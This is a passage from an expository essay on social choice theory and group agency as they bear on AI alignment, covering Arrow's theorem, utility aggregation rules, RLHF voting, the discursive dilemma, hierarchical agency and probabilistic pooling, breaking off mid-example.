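One can avoid the theorem's conclusion by dropping the first condition and considering only groups whose preferences are single-peaked. In such a group, the options can be arranged on a line so that each member likes an option less the further it is from their favourite in either direction, as is often true of room temperatures. If the group has an odd number of members, majority voting produces no cycles, and the winner is the median member's favourite. Ana, Ben and the assistant have single-peaked preferences if the options are arranged as X, Y, Z. Their favourites are X, Z and X, so the median is X. No arrangement works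 for Carla, Dev and Eve, because each option is somebody's last choice, and a member's last choice must be at one end of the line.

This helps an observer who can check that a particular group has single-peaked preferences, but not a designer whose system has to serve any group. People who agree that options differ only in price may have single-peaked preferences, while those who also care about location may not.

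Another way to avoid the problem is to use more information than the members' rankings. Baum suggests that if Carla and Dev only slightly prefer B to C while Eve strongly prefers C, then C might be the best option. A sum of utilities takes into account how strong the preferences are and never produces a cycle. It also satisfies a version of independence, since the comparison between X and Y depends only on the members' utilities for X and Y.

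However, as Baum notes, this requires comparing strength of preference between people. Without such comparisons, utilities do not help. When the group compares X with Y, Ana's utilities of 10 and 6 show only that she prefers X, because her zero point and unit are arbitrary. Arrow's theorem therefore still applies, as Amartya Sen proved in 1970. Anyone who uses utilities to avoid Arrow's result has to make interpersonal comparisons.

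Some people also refuse to put a finite strength on what they value. Baum gives the example of one person who thinks excessive pollution should be absolutely prohibited and another who thinks any restriction on how people drive should be. A machine that measured the strength of these views might find them both infinite and opposed. It could add them up if it capped them, but capping would misrepresent what both people believe.

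The remaining option is to give up independence, as most voting rules do. Conitzer and colleagues say this is the literature's general lesson for anyone who has only rankings to work with and wants to avoid dictators, oligarchies and members with vetoes. But there are many ways to give up independence, and Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters.

| Number of voters | First | Second | Third |
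|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

The Borda count gives an option 2 points for each first place and 1 for each second place. C wins with 25 points, against 24 for B and 20 for A. Instant runoff eliminates the option with the fewest first places, which is C, and then A beats B by 12 votes to 11. The majority preferences form a cycle here, and ranked pairs breaks it by discarding the narrowest one, A over B, which leaves the ranking B, C, A. All three rules treat every voter alike, yet each picks a different winner from the same ballots.

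Without independence, adding an option can also change which of the existing options wins. Conitzer and colleagues imagine people voting on where to have dinner, 52% of whom prefer a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one. Somebody then lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options. Its supporters split evenly between the floors, so the Indian restaurant wins with 48% of first-place votes. Rescaling everybody's utilities to the same range had a similar defect, since adding the terrible option V changed the choice from X to Z. This problem arises in practice for chatbots because many of the answers people compare are close paraphrases of each other.

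A rule can also assign each option a probability and choose at random. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) discusses maximal lotteries, which set the probabilities so that no other option or lottery would beat the chosen lottery on average, counting the majority's margin in each comparison. For Carla, Dev and Eve, each option gets a one-third chance. For the 23 voters, A gets 3/11, B gets 7/11 and C gets 1/11. For Ana's group, X gets all the probability because it beats both of the others, however much Ben dislikes it. This is a reasonable way to make a decision in a cycle, but it gives only the odds of choosing each option to someone who wants to know the group's goal.

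### Three rules for Ana, Ben and the assistant

Sen also asked what each rule assumes about comparisons between people. One way to find out is to change the utility numbers without changing anyone's preferences and see whether the group's choice changes. The table below does this for the sum of the utilities, their product, and the worst-off rule, or maximin, which ranks options only by the lowest utility each gives anyone.

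| Rule | X | Y | Z | Choice | If Ben's utilities are tripled | If 10 is added to each of Ben's utilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 18 | 16 | 10 | X | Z | X |
| Worst-off | 0 | 5 | 0 | Y | Y | X |
| Product | 0 | 150 | 0 | Y | Y | X |

Summing utilities requires comparing different members' gains and losses, as Harsanyi did with the Mozart ticket. Tripling Ben's utilities therefore changes the choice, but adding 10 to each of them does not.

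Maximin assumes that we can compare how well off people are, but it does not require knowing how much more one person gains than another loses. The result depends on Ben being as badly off with X as Ana is with Z. If Ben is 10 units better off under every option than the table shows, then the assistant is worst off with X, at 8, and the group should choose X. The political philosopher John Rawls made maximin famous by arguing that institutions should favour the least well-off.

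The product does not require a common unit, because tripling Ben's utilities triples the product for every option. But it does require a meaningful zero for each member. In the table, zero is each member's worst option, so X and Z both score 0. Zero could instead be what each member would get if they failed to agree. If that is 10 units below each member's worst option, X and Y tie with a product of 3,600 each. If failure would be even worse for everyone, X has the highest product.

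Halpern and colleagues compare two options to show how the product of people's utilities differs from the sum. The first gives everyone a utility of 2, and the second gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The sums are equal, but for one person from each half the products are 4 and 3, so the product favours equality.

Members' preferences can still rule out many group goals. With the original numbers, neither majority voting nor any of the three rules picks Z, and if everyone preferred Y, all four would pick Y. In a group that mostly agrees, the choice of rule may not matter. The sceptical view is right about the cases where it does. Somebody who says that Ana's group "really" wants X rather than Y is relying on a comparison between people or a principle of fairness, and neither is in the members' preferences.

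### Whose views count and how to measure them

Before applying any rule, one must decide who the members are and find out what they want. Baum calls these steps standing and measurement, and he thinks they can matter as much as aggregation.

If the rule is the sum, the outcome for Ana's group depends on whether the assistant has standing. X wins if the assistant is counted and, as in the weather example, Y wins if it is not. One reason to leave it out is that it learned its preferences from Ana, so counting it may amount to counting her twice. But Baum considers it arguable that a sufficiently advanced AI should have standing. He also points out that AI systems are easy to copy, so they could outvote everybody else if they had standing.

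Standing also matters for simpler machines. If a self-driving car learns how to drive from its passengers, the preferences of the people who breathe its exhaust don't count. Baum cites a study in which the energy efficiency of autonomous vehicles varied by 13% depending on their programming, which adds up to a large effect across a worldwide fleet.

Measuring values is difficult because people do not have one consistent set of them. Baum describes an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that copied her driving would go fast, but one that followed her views on how people should drive would save energy. He also cites a review of 41 studies of how much people discount the future, which found annual rates from −6% to infinity. A rate of −6% means caring slightly more about the future than the present, and an infinite rate means not caring about the future at all. Much of the variation seems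 to come from how the researchers measured discounting.

The rule can also affect what people report. Conitzer and colleagues give the example of three people rating a chatbot's answer from 0 to 10. One thinks it deserves a 3 and expects each of the others to give it a 6. If the system uses the average, an honest report produces a 5, but reporting 0 lowers it to 4, closer to what this person wants. With the median, the result is 6 either way, so there is no reason to lie. In general, though, people can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences under any reasonable voting rule.

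Baum argues that designers cannot avoid these decisions by telling an AI to work out the answers from society's views, because it would need to know whose views to consult and how. He compares this to women gaining the vote in countries where only men could vote on the question. In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, he also warns that people with power might change the group's membership to get the result they want, even through fertility policy or genocide.

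He concludes that using social choice does not relieve designers of ethical responsibility. This seems right, but some choices are less arbitrary than others. For example, there are good reasons to count people who breathe a car's exhaust, and a designer who states those reasons lets others challenge them.

### Social choice in the design of AI systems

Conitzer and colleagues want AI developers to choose their aggregation rules explicitly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chatbots, people say which of several answers they prefer. Developers use these judgements to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then train the chatbot to earn high scores. This process combines the judgements of people who disagree, although developers may not have thought of it as choosing a voting rule.

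One of their proposals is to have a jury rank the answers in each set. A voting rule chosen in advance would combine the jurors' rankings, and the reward model would learn from the result. Another is to train a model that predicts how a person with given characteristics would rate an answer. The developer could then simulate ratings from a sample that represents everyone the system affects and combine them with, say, a sum or a maximin rule. The simulated vote could even run each time somebody asks the chatbot a question.

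This would make the rule visible, so people could criticise or change it, but it would not show which rule to use. Simulated voters also add a source of error, because the predictions may be wrong about the people who gave the least feedback.

Conitzer and colleagues suggest that a voting rule could also combine ethical principles instead of people's preferences, with each principle used to rank a chatbot's answers. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik write in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that research on machine ethics usually combines moral values and deals with uncertainty, while research on value alignment tends to combine the views of different people, often implicitly. A committee whose members each have mixed principles has to combine each member's principles as well as the members' views.

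A group may also do better by not choosing a common goal. Diners who disagree about restaurants can split up, and developers could build different AI systems for different communities. Halpern and colleagues describe more recent work that trains several reward models to represent different views. A chatbot could then show users several answers, pick the one that suits a particular user, or write a statement that most people would accept. This works for a question about poetry, but not for a government that needs one policy for everybody. Conitzer and colleagues also worry that separate systems with different goals could come into conflict.

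### Negotiated standards in place of aggregated preferences

Because of these difficulties, *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* gives up aggregate preferences as a target and proposes that AI systems follow standards negotiated by the people they affect, with different standards for different roles. Self-driving cars would follow the rules of the road, and an assistant would help its user without harming others. People would need to agree only on how a certain kind of system should behave, not on how to compare everybody's utilities.

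For example, most users might enjoy a chatbot that writes stories copied from copyrighted books. Adding up their preferences would favour allowing it, but a negotiated standard could give copyright holders a veto, on the grounds that they could reasonably reject the majority's preference.

People may not reach an agreement. The paper argues that AI systems could then follow norms that people would hypothetically agree to, and that each party can use its own system where that system has little effect on outsiders. It also argues that people will probably find it much easier to agree on norms than on how to compare all possible consequences.

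That last point is plausible. Ana and Ben might well agree that nobody should have to accept their worst option, which selects Y without any numbers. But Ana might refuse, since she and the assistant can outvote Ben and get X. Whether she has a reason to compromise depends on what happens if negotiations fail. The paper says that a fair agreement may only need to benefit everyone compared with a fair starting point, or may need to be one that nobody could reasonably reject. Either test needs a judgement about fairness, much as the product of utilities needs a zero. Negotiation can make that judgement more legitimate by involving the people it affects, which is an advantage over a programmer choosing the weights, but it still does not derive the group's goal from preferences alone.

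### Whether disagreement would shrink with reflection

The main reply to the sceptical view is that people disagree partly because they are ignorant or have not thought things through. In 2004, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligent AI should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought more clearly and "had grown up farther together" (quoted in Baum). If their wishes then converged, the choice of rule would matter much less.

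This is a good reply when people disagree because of mistaken beliefs. Ana and Ben's bet on the weather would lose its appeal if they both knew the forecast. The reply is less convincing when their interests conflict. If X would save Ana's job and cost Ben his, they could both know all the facts and still want different things. Reflection might lead them to agree on what is fair, but that is a prediction about their moral views that nobody has been able to test.

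The proposal also assumes that the result depends little on how the reflection happens. Yudkowsky preferred group deliberation to solitary thought because he expected social forces to make people nicer. Baum replies that groups are prone to groupthink and favour their own members, and that many of the best moral philosophers worked largely alone. If the two methods lead to different conclusions, somebody has to choose between them.

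Baum also doubts that reflection always improves people's values. His example is the philosopher David Benatar, who argues that bringing people into existence harms them without benefiting them, and concludes that humanity should die out. Baum thinks Benatar's values were probably better before he worked them out so carefully. This is only one case, and a defender of extrapolation could say that it begs the question, because it judges a considered view by the standards of an unconsidered one. But it shows that people who endorse reflection in general may not accept every conclusion it leads them to.

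Even Yudkowsky did not expect complete agreement. He suggested that a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a slight, muddled preference held by 60%. This is a rule for combining preferences, and it requires comparing their strength across people.

### Which rules people use

If a rule has to be chosen, one might ask which rule people favour. Gates, Griffiths and Dragan (2020), in *How to Be Helpful to Multiple People at Once*, asked people recruited online to imagine being a hotel manager who has to serve the same drink to two guests. A table showed how much each guest would enjoy each of four drinks. In one example, the guests' scores were 3 and 4 for the first drink, which is the most equal option; 5 and 8 for the second, which is best for the worse-off guest; 4 and 11 for the third, which has the highest total; and 2 and 12 for the fourth, which makes one guest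 as happy as possible.

Each participant saw 20 tables. The experiment had five versions, with 33 to 36 participants each. In some, the manager was a robot, and in two of these the guests were described as friends or as strangers. In another, participants were told that they were one of the guests but not which one.

In the basic version, people's choices matched maximin best, scoring 19.7 standard errors above random choice, compared with 11.2 for the total and 10.9 for equality. Because the same drink is often best by several measures, Gates and colleagues also fitted a model that gave each measure a weight. When they treated all participants as one person, maximin got all the weight in the basic version and all three robot versions.

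The exception was the version where participants did not know which guest they were, in which the model gave 52% of the weight to maximin and 48% to the total. These participants were in nearly the same position as Harsanyi's impartial observer, who would maximise the total. They moved towards the total, as Harsanyi would have predicted, but only about halfway. Gates and colleagues suggest that they may have seen the task more as a gamble and less as a question of fairness.

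In a second experiment, participants served two or three drinks in a row to the same guests. Their choices fitted maximin best when the researchers added up each guest's enjoyment over all the drinks, which suggests that participants kept a running total. A third experiment gave 60 new participants the totals directly, and maximin again fitted best.

These results are useful for designing robots that people will find considerate, but they don't show that maximin is the right rule. One reason is that participants saw both guests' enjoyment on a common scale, which real preferences lack, so they never had to ask whether one guest's 5 was the same as the other's.

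What people favour also seems to vary with who they are and what they are asked. Gates and colleagues describe a study by Engelmann and Strobel in which participants often chose the highest total, and a follow-up by Fehr and colleagues in which people from outside economics chose it far less often. In a study by Herreiner and Puppe, people dividing items among three recipients tended to give each a utility of 45, although another division would have made everyone better off, with utilities of 48, 60 and 52. A machine that copied this choice would violate even the Pareto condition. Gates and colleagues suspect that the arithmetic was too complicated, and if so, the choice may not reflect what participants valued.

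Gates and colleagues say it is not clear that decision-makers should automatically copy what people do intuitively. Adopting a rule because most participants used it would also be somewhat circular, since that already treats majority opinion as the way to settle disagreements about rules. One could instead look for the rule whose strongest opponents object to it least, which might not be the rule most participants used.

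## The view that groups have goals of their own

The rule a group chooses can lead it to a judgement (a yes-or-no answer to a question) or a plan that few or none of its members support. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit conclude that some groups have attitudes of their own, which can differ from what most of their members think. Their argument starts with judgements and only later covers intentions and goals.

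### The discursive dilemma

*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit 2002) uses an example from the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager. Three judges have to decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, he is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and he breached it.

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
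| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge's answers are consistent. But if the court followed the majority on every question, it would hold that there was a contract, that the defendant breached it and that he is not liable.

The court could have the judges vote only on liability, which is a conclusion-based procedure. The defendant is then found not liable by two votes to one. Or the judges could vote on whether there was a contract and whether he breached it, and the court could apply the law to their findings. Under this premise-based procedure he is liable, even though the judges' opinions are the same.

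When a group votes on three premises, it can even adopt a conclusion that all its members reject. Suppose three employees who own their company are considering giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree that this is worth doing if and only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and they can all bear the loss. Each employee doubts a different one of these premises, so all three oppose the sacrifice, but each premise still has the support of two employees. If the chair holds a vote on each premise and draws the conclusion from the results, the group gives up the pay rise.

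List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. A group that follows its members' majority view on every question cannot be certain that its views will be consistent. One way to make them consistent is to give priority to the premises. Another is to keep the majority's conclusion and reject one of the premises, for example by deciding that the guard would not work after all.

### List and Pettit's theorem

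Other voting rules have the same problem. List and Pettit consider groups of two or more people who have to judge at least two separate propositions, such as "there was a contract" and "there was a breach", as well as whether both are true. They prove that no procedure can meet all of these conditions:

- **Universal domain.** The procedure works for any judgements the members might have, as long as each member's own judgements are rational.
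- **Anonymity.** The result stays the same if members swap their sets of judgements.
- **Systematicity.** The group's judgement on a proposition depends only on which members accept that proposition, and it depends on them in the same way for every proposition.
- **Collective rationality.** The group accepts either each proposition or its negation, never accepts both, and accepts whatever follows from the propositions it has accepted.

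The case of the three judges shows why. Under anonymity and systematicity, whether the court accepts a proposition depends only on how many judges support it. "There was a contract", "there was a breach" and "there was not both a contract and a breach" each have two supporters, so the court must accept all three or none. Accepting all three is contradictory. If the court accepts none, it must accept the negation of the last one, that there was both a contract and a breach. This implies that there was a contract, which the court did not accept.

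The proof extends to any larger odd number of members by adding pairs in which one member accepts both propositions and the other rejects both, so the three statements still have equal support. If the number of members is even, they can split evenly over whether both propositions are true, and the procedure would have to accept both sides or neither.

The result resembles Arrow's theorem about rankings, and List and Pettit compare the two at length in a second paper, *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2004). The ways of avoiding the two results are also similar. Majority voting gives consistent judgements if an odd number of members can stand in a line so that, for every proposition, everyone who accepts it is on one side of everyone who rejects it. The group then adopts the median member's judgements. The three judges cannot line up like this, because each disagrees with both of the others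 about some proposition and so would have to stand at an end, and a line has only two ends.

A group can also give someone the authority to resolve conflicts, as many companies do with their directors, or it can require more than a simple majority. A threshold of more than two-thirds guarantees consistency when there are three propositions to decide. Three judges would have to be unanimous to meet it, and this court would then reach no judgement about the contract, the breach or the liability.

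The premise-based procedure gives up systematicity, because it treats premises and conclusions differently. This is often sensible, but it requires agreement on which propositions are the premises, and List and Pettit point out that people may disagree about this. One employee may start from the danger and the cost, while another is surer that the sacrifice would be a mistake and reasons backwards from there.

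### From consistent judgements to group intentions

A group can face the dilemma over time even if it never votes on several connected questions at once. In *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, Pettit (2003) gives the example of a political party that decides its policies by majority vote over several months. The members assume that the party cannot increase two kinds of spending without raising taxes.

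| | March: raise taxes? | June: raise defence spending? | September: raise other spending? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | No | Yes | No |
| Member B | No | No | Yes |
| Member C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | No | Yes | Yes |

Each member has a consistent budget, but the party would not. Pettit argues that such a party would become a laughing stock and could not effectively pursue its purpose. It therefore has to make its positions consistent as a group, which he calls collectivising reason. It can occasionally drop an earlier commitment, but if it did so every time, nobody would take its commitments seriously. So it must often let past decisions settle new ones. In September that means refusing to increase other spending, although two of the three members want to.

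Pettit thinks that a group that does this has beliefs and intentions. On his view, something has them if it forms, revises and acts on them in a reasonably rational way over time. The general public does not do this. Polls may show that most people want lower taxes, more defence spending and more spending on everything else, but it would be unfair to accuse the public of inconsistency, since each person may have a consistent view. Voters could, however, fairly expect a party that announced all three policies to explain itself. Because such groups can answer for their positions, Pettit calls them persons, although of a "bloodless, bounded, and crudely robotic variety". They have no perception or memory of their own, no degrees of belief, and views only on matters that concern their purpose.

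Pettit uses the example of the employees to move from judgements to intentions. When the chair announces the result, the company is committed to giving up the pay rise and disposed to act accordingly, so Pettit says it intends to give it up. None of the employees has this intention at that moment. They form intentions to play their parts afterwards, because of what the group has decided.

### What an observer needs to know

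Pettit doesn't think any of this is mysterious. If we copied all the members' judgements, along with their willingness to accept the procedure, we would also copy the group's judgements and intentions. But we can't work out the group's view on a question just from its members' views on that question.

In a second court, Judges 1 and 2 both think there was a breach but no valid contract, while Judge 3 again accepts both. The votes on liability are no, no and yes, as in the first court. But under the premise-based procedure, the first court finds the defendant liable and the second does not, because most of its judges deny that there was a valid contract. So even an observer who knew the procedure could not infer either court's verdict from the judges' views on liability alone.

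The same applies to plans. Someone who asked the employees whether they wanted to give up their pay rise would hear three refusals and predict the wrong decision. To predict the right one, they would need to ask about the danger, the guard and the cost, and to know that the chair takes a vote on each. An observer therefore needs evidence of the group's procedure, which they might find in a charter or in minutes, or infer from whether the group lets old decisions settle new questions. The procedure may be unwritten, because Pettit counts members as endorsing a procedure if they could object or leave and don't.

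The order of the party's decisions also matters. If the party had voted on other spending in June and on defence in September, it would have committed itself to raising other spending and then had to refuse the increase for defence, even though its members' views were the same. An observer who knew exactly what budget each member wanted would still need the party's record to tell which budget the party wanted.

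### The individualist objection

Many philosophers deny that groups literally have beliefs or goals. In the mid-1970s, Anthony Quinton argued that we attribute them to groups only as shorthand. On his view, saying that the industrial working class is determined to resist anti-union laws just means that all or most industrial workers are. His account seems right about the working class, but it fails for the employees' company, which intends to do something that all its members voted against.

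The philosopher Kirk Ludwig defends a better version of the objection in *From Plural to Institutional Agency* (2017), one that takes account of people's roles and the rules they accept. On his account, saying that the US Supreme Court ruled in 1896 that segregation was constitutional means that the justices at the time, and nobody else, made that ruling. They were justices because enough people accepted the rules that create that role. *Do corporations have minds of their own?* (2017) gives a similar account of corporations, whose goals are often supposed to be independent of the people who work there at any one time. On this approach, an individualist can easily explain the pay sacrifice, because the employees are carrying out the result of a procedure they accepted.

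Ludwig also argues that institutions are not agents. He holds that an agent's beliefs and intentions make sense only as part of a large web of connected attitudes, and that an institution has too few attitudes to form one. A committee, for example, might have only a handful. As Bratman explains in a review of the book, List and Pettit agree that agents need such a web but think that groups which resolve discursive dilemmas have one. Bratman wonders why an institution should need as rich a web as a person does. He adds that explaining something is different from showing that it does not exist. A theory of the psychological processes behind a person's actions does not show that people never act, and an account of roles and shared plans might likewise explain what it is for an institution to act.

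Bratman also thinks that Ludwig's account leaves out people it should include. Ludwig takes a corporation's members to be its shareholders, so statements about what the corporation does are not directly about managers who own no shares. A judge who does her job only for the salary, with no intention of supporting the state's institutions, would not count as a member of the state. Bratman suggests counting such people as members if their reasons for cooperating come from incentives or authority that other members have deliberately set up.

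Another objection is that group agents exist but are not independent of individuals in any interesting way. List and Pettit claim in *Group Agency* (2011) that facts about group agents are not readily reducible to facts about individuals and cannot be predicted from facts about the members. *How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012) replies that this does not follow from the discursive dilemma. A group may often have to believe what few of its members believe, and its belief about one proposition may depend on their attitudes to others, but neither fact makes its beliefs unpredictable. For example, anyone who knows the court's procedure and how the judges will vote on the contract and the breach can predict the verdict with certainty. Predicting what a large company will do is much harder, but that could be because there are so many people and rules to keep track of.

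Individualists can also point out that members know how the procedure works. Judge 1 believes there was a contract but no breach, so he thinks the defendant should not be held liable. If he expects to lose the vote on the breach, he can get the result he wants by voting against the contract. The court then finds that there was no contract, although two of its three judges believe there was one. This finding is easy to explain by what Judge 1 wanted, but would be hard to explain if the court were treated as a single mind weighing the evidence.

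*What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* tests empirically whether the discursive dilemma commits social scientists to group minds, and concludes that it does not. The study found no gap between the attitudes of groups and those of their members. It suggests instead that we expect a different sort of rationality from individuals than from the majority-voting structures they use to cooperate. On this view, research on combining judgements is useful for designing institutions but does not show whether groups have minds.

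This dispute matters less for inferring a group's goal than it may seem to. Pettit and Ludwig could both predict that the company will give up the pay rise, because both take into account the procedure that the employees have accepted. They disagree about whether to call the result the company's own intention. Quinton's view, however, gives the wrong prediction.

### How far the result carries from judgements to goals

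The theorem is about yes-or-no judgements, but goals often come in degrees, and averaging numbers does not create the same problem. Suppose the court counts each yes as a probability of 1 and each no as 0, and takes the average. It gives a probability of 2/3 to the contract, 2/3 to the breach and 1/3 to both together. These probabilities are coherent, and each depends only on what the judges think about that one proposition. A weighted sum of utilities works the same way, so the theorem does not apply to a group that already has Harsanyi's weights.

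But the court still has to reach a verdict. If it accepts every claim with a probability above one half and rejects the rest, it again finds that there was a contract and a breach but no liability. The dilemma also remains for the many group goals that are yes-or-no commitments, such as the policies in a party's manifesto. It can arise for rankings too, since the majority cycle among Carla, Dev and Eve is an inconsistent set of judgements about which option is better.

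A more serious limitation is that the employees may not disagree about goals. They may all want a safe workplace that they can afford, and disagree only about the danger, the guard and their finances. Giving up the pay rise is a means to that end. Pettit assumes that a group has a shared purpose and does not try to explain what having one involves. His example therefore shows that a group can adopt a plan that none of its members supports, but not that it can have an ultimate aim that none of them shares.

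The dilemma can still affect ultimate aims when a group adopts several of them separately. For example, three founders of a charity might vote separately on whether it should protect wildlife, promote tourism and create jobs. Each founder opposes a different one of these aims and supports the other two. All three aims therefore win a majority and the charity adopts them, although no founder wants that combination. If its rules require it to choose projects that serve all three, it might open a safari park that every founder would have voted against.

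Even so, each of the charity's aims has two supporters. Majority voting on one aim at a time can produce a combination that nobody wants, although each aim in it has majority support. An aim that no current member supports has to come from somewhere other than their votes. For example, the trustees of an old foundation may spend its money on a cause that its founder cared about but none of them do. An observer could learn about that aim from the trust deed, but not by asking the trustees what they value.

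## The view that agents made of agents need a theory of their own

List and Pettit explain how a group can reach positions that its members reject. A group can also change what its members want, which is one reason the Prague group wants a new theory of composite agents. Jan Kulveit, who founded the Prague group, argues in *Hierarchical Agency* that we lack good mathematics for such agents, and he calls this a critical missing piece in AI alignment.

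### Why game theory is not enough

Kulveit is interested in systems with at least two layers, each worth describing as agents in Dennett's sense. A company contains departments, which contain people. States and animal bodies have a similar structure, and he sometimes thinks of his own mind as having parts that want different things, such as reducing the risks from AI, drinking good tea and spending time with his partner. The higher layer can be weaker than the lower one. A university's tea appreciation society, for example, may have goals of its own but is probably a much weaker agent than any of its members.

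Kulveit told Filan in *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* that game theory works well for agents on the same level, such as two people, two companies or two countries. He thinks no comparably good theory exists for the relation between a company and its employees.

His main example is a cult. He thinks that a cult takes agency away from its members, who come to resemble robots carrying out its strategy. But the members approve of what they are doing, and their utility functions match the cult's. Any positive weights in Harsanyi's sum therefore give the cult's goal, and the Pareto condition holds, so the sum doesn't reveal a problem. The problem seems to be how the members came to want that goal, and their utility functions contain no information about that.

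Conversely, if too much agency moves down to the parts, the whole becomes weak or falls apart. Kulveit regards cancer as a failure of this kind, in which one part of the body violates its contract with the rest. He thinks both levels gain in a family that works well, because belonging to the family makes its members more capable. He admits that how to measure this is an open question.

### What the theory would have to do

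Kulveit wants a theory that meets these requirements:

- The whole and its parts are the same kind of mathematical object. If agents vote and the result is a contract, the theory fails, because a contract isn't an agent.
- The theory works at any number of levels, so a whole can in turn be part of something larger. No level, such as that of individual humans, is the only one with real agents.
- The objects have beliefs and goals, which can differ between levels.
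- An agent can have goals about other levels. For example, a company may want its employees to be more loyal.

Kulveit thinks that social choice theory describes only how the parts influence the whole, and that its results are usually a different kind of thing from the agents who vote. The first complaint is more serious, because Harsanyi's theorem can give Ana's group a utility function but does not describe how the group might change Ana's own. The second is not entirely fair, because Arrow's rules turn rankings into a ranking, and Harsanyi's theorem turns utility functions into a utility function, which one could then combine with those of other groups.

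He also considers Cartesian frames, the mathematician Scott Garrabrant's framework for dividing the world into an agent and its environment. The framework's objects represent actions rather than goals, so one can't use it to say that a cult wants its members to be more cultish.

Markets come closer, because traders influence the market and the market influences traders. Some theories describe a mind as an auction in which many simple agents bid to control its next action. But Kulveit told Filan that he finds these theories too limited, because their agents can interact only by bidding, whereas the people in a company also advise one another and make private deals. He also worries that agents with less computing power would lose out. Filan mentioned one theory that partly addresses this by giving every agent an income, so that an unlucky agent can eventually bid again.

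Kulveit has more hope for active inference, a theory from neuroscience. According to the theory, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and tries to reduce its errors by changing either the prediction or the world. Someone who predicts that they will be holding a cup of tea can make the prediction true by picking one up. Beliefs and goals are then both predictions, which would make it easier to use one kind of object at every level. Kulveit doesn't claim that anyone has yet turned this into the theory he wants.

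He compares the situation with the time before game theory, when understanding of conflict and cooperation was scattered across books on military strategy, gambling and ethics. He hopes mathematics could similarly make sense of ideas such as being kind to oneself, which he thinks of as a relation between a person and the parts of their mind. The comparison is a reason to look for a theory, but it isn't evidence that one exists, since many informal ideas have never become mathematical.

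Richard Ngo, an independent AI researcher, prefers the term "coalitional agency" for the same general idea. He points out that a theory can be hierarchical while describing each layer differently, which would not meet Kulveit's first requirement. Coalitions usually contain smaller coalitions. For example, a political party has factions, and the countries in an alliance have provinces.

### A simple definition of collective intent

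A reviewer of Kulveit's post agrees that we need to know when a system of agents counts as a single agent. If a person counts as one, their conflicting parts may not matter for alignment.

The reviewer proposes a deliberately simple test, under which an agent has intent if some combination of beliefs and a utility function would make its decision strictly better than every alternative. To apply it to a group, one treats the members' choices as a single decision and everyone else's choices as part of the world the group has beliefs about.

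Suppose that two agents can each choose heads, choose tails or toss a fair coin, and both toss. Each agent passes the test individually. For example, the first might want the two results to match and believe that the other would respond to heads with tails and to tails with heads, which would make tossing its only good choice. The pair does not pass, because tossing two coins gives each of the four combinations a probability of one quarter, and choosing the combination that the pair values most is always at least as good. Tossing is therefore never the pair's only best decision. If one agent instead chooses heads and the other chooses tails, the pair passes, because that combination might be exactly what it wants.

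By this definition, Carla, Dev and Eve would not show a collective intent by drawing lots among their three options, as long as nobody outside the group reacts to what they do. That seems right, since their lack of a common goal is why they draw lots.

The test is too easy to pass in other cases. Two strangers who choose heads and tails in separate rooms also count as having a collective intent. We can invent a utility function that fits what they did, just as Dennett could invent beliefs and desires for a lectern. Many other utility functions would fit too, so the test doesn't show what a group wants even when the group passes it. The reviewer calls the model "extremely simplistic" and thinks that a full theory would first require a better theory of single agents.

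### Agents as probability distributions

*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2026) develops a theory that meets some of Kulveit's requirements. It represents each agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, and the agent acts by drawing an outcome at random from that distribution. An agent that likes cats, for example, gives a high probability to seeing itself stroke a cat. For a language model, the outcomes are the words or word fragments that could come next. Combining several distributions produces another distribution, so an agent made of agents is the same kind of object as its parts.

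An agent's utility for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives to that outcome:

U<sub>i</sub>(o) = log P<sub>i</sub>(o)

One can also turn utilities into probabilities with the softmax function. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each utility, then divides each result by the total so that they add up to 1.

There are two main ways to combine the members' distributions, using weights β<sub>1</sub> to β<sub>n</sub> that add up to 1. Linear pooling, which Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler used for beliefs, takes a weighted average of the probabilities:

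P(o) = β<sub>1</sub>P<sub>1</sub>(o) + … + β<sub>n</sub>P<sub>n</sub>(o)

This is equivalent to picking a member at random, with probabilities equal to the weights, and letting that member decide. Logarithmic pooling multiplies the probabilities instead, after raising each to the power of the member's weight:

P(o) = P<sub>1</sub>(o)<sup>β<sub>1</sub></sup> × … × P<sub>n</sub>(o)<sup>β<sub>n</sub></sup> / Z

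Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If any member with a positive weight gives an outcome zero probability, the group does too, so each such member has a veto that they would not have under linear pooling.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a weighted sum of the members' utilities, so logarithmic pooling is Harsanyi's sum followed by softmax. For example, the average utilities of Ana, Ben and the assistant are 6 for X, about 5.33 for Y and 3.33 for Z. Softmax turns these into probabilities of about 63%, 32% and 4%. The ranking is the same as in Harsanyi's sum, but a group that maximised the sum would always choose X.

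Lee and colleagues also derive both rules from Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one distribution predicts outcomes drawn from another. The linear pool is the distribution that best predicts, on a weighted average, outcomes drawn from the members' distributions. The logarithmic pool is the distribution whose outcomes the members' distributions best predict, on the same average. Neither rule is arbitrary, but choosing between them means deciding which kind of error matters.

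The choice can reverse the group's ranking. Suppose that Fay and Gus are going on holiday together and have equal weights.

| | Coast | City | Mountains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fay | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Gus | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
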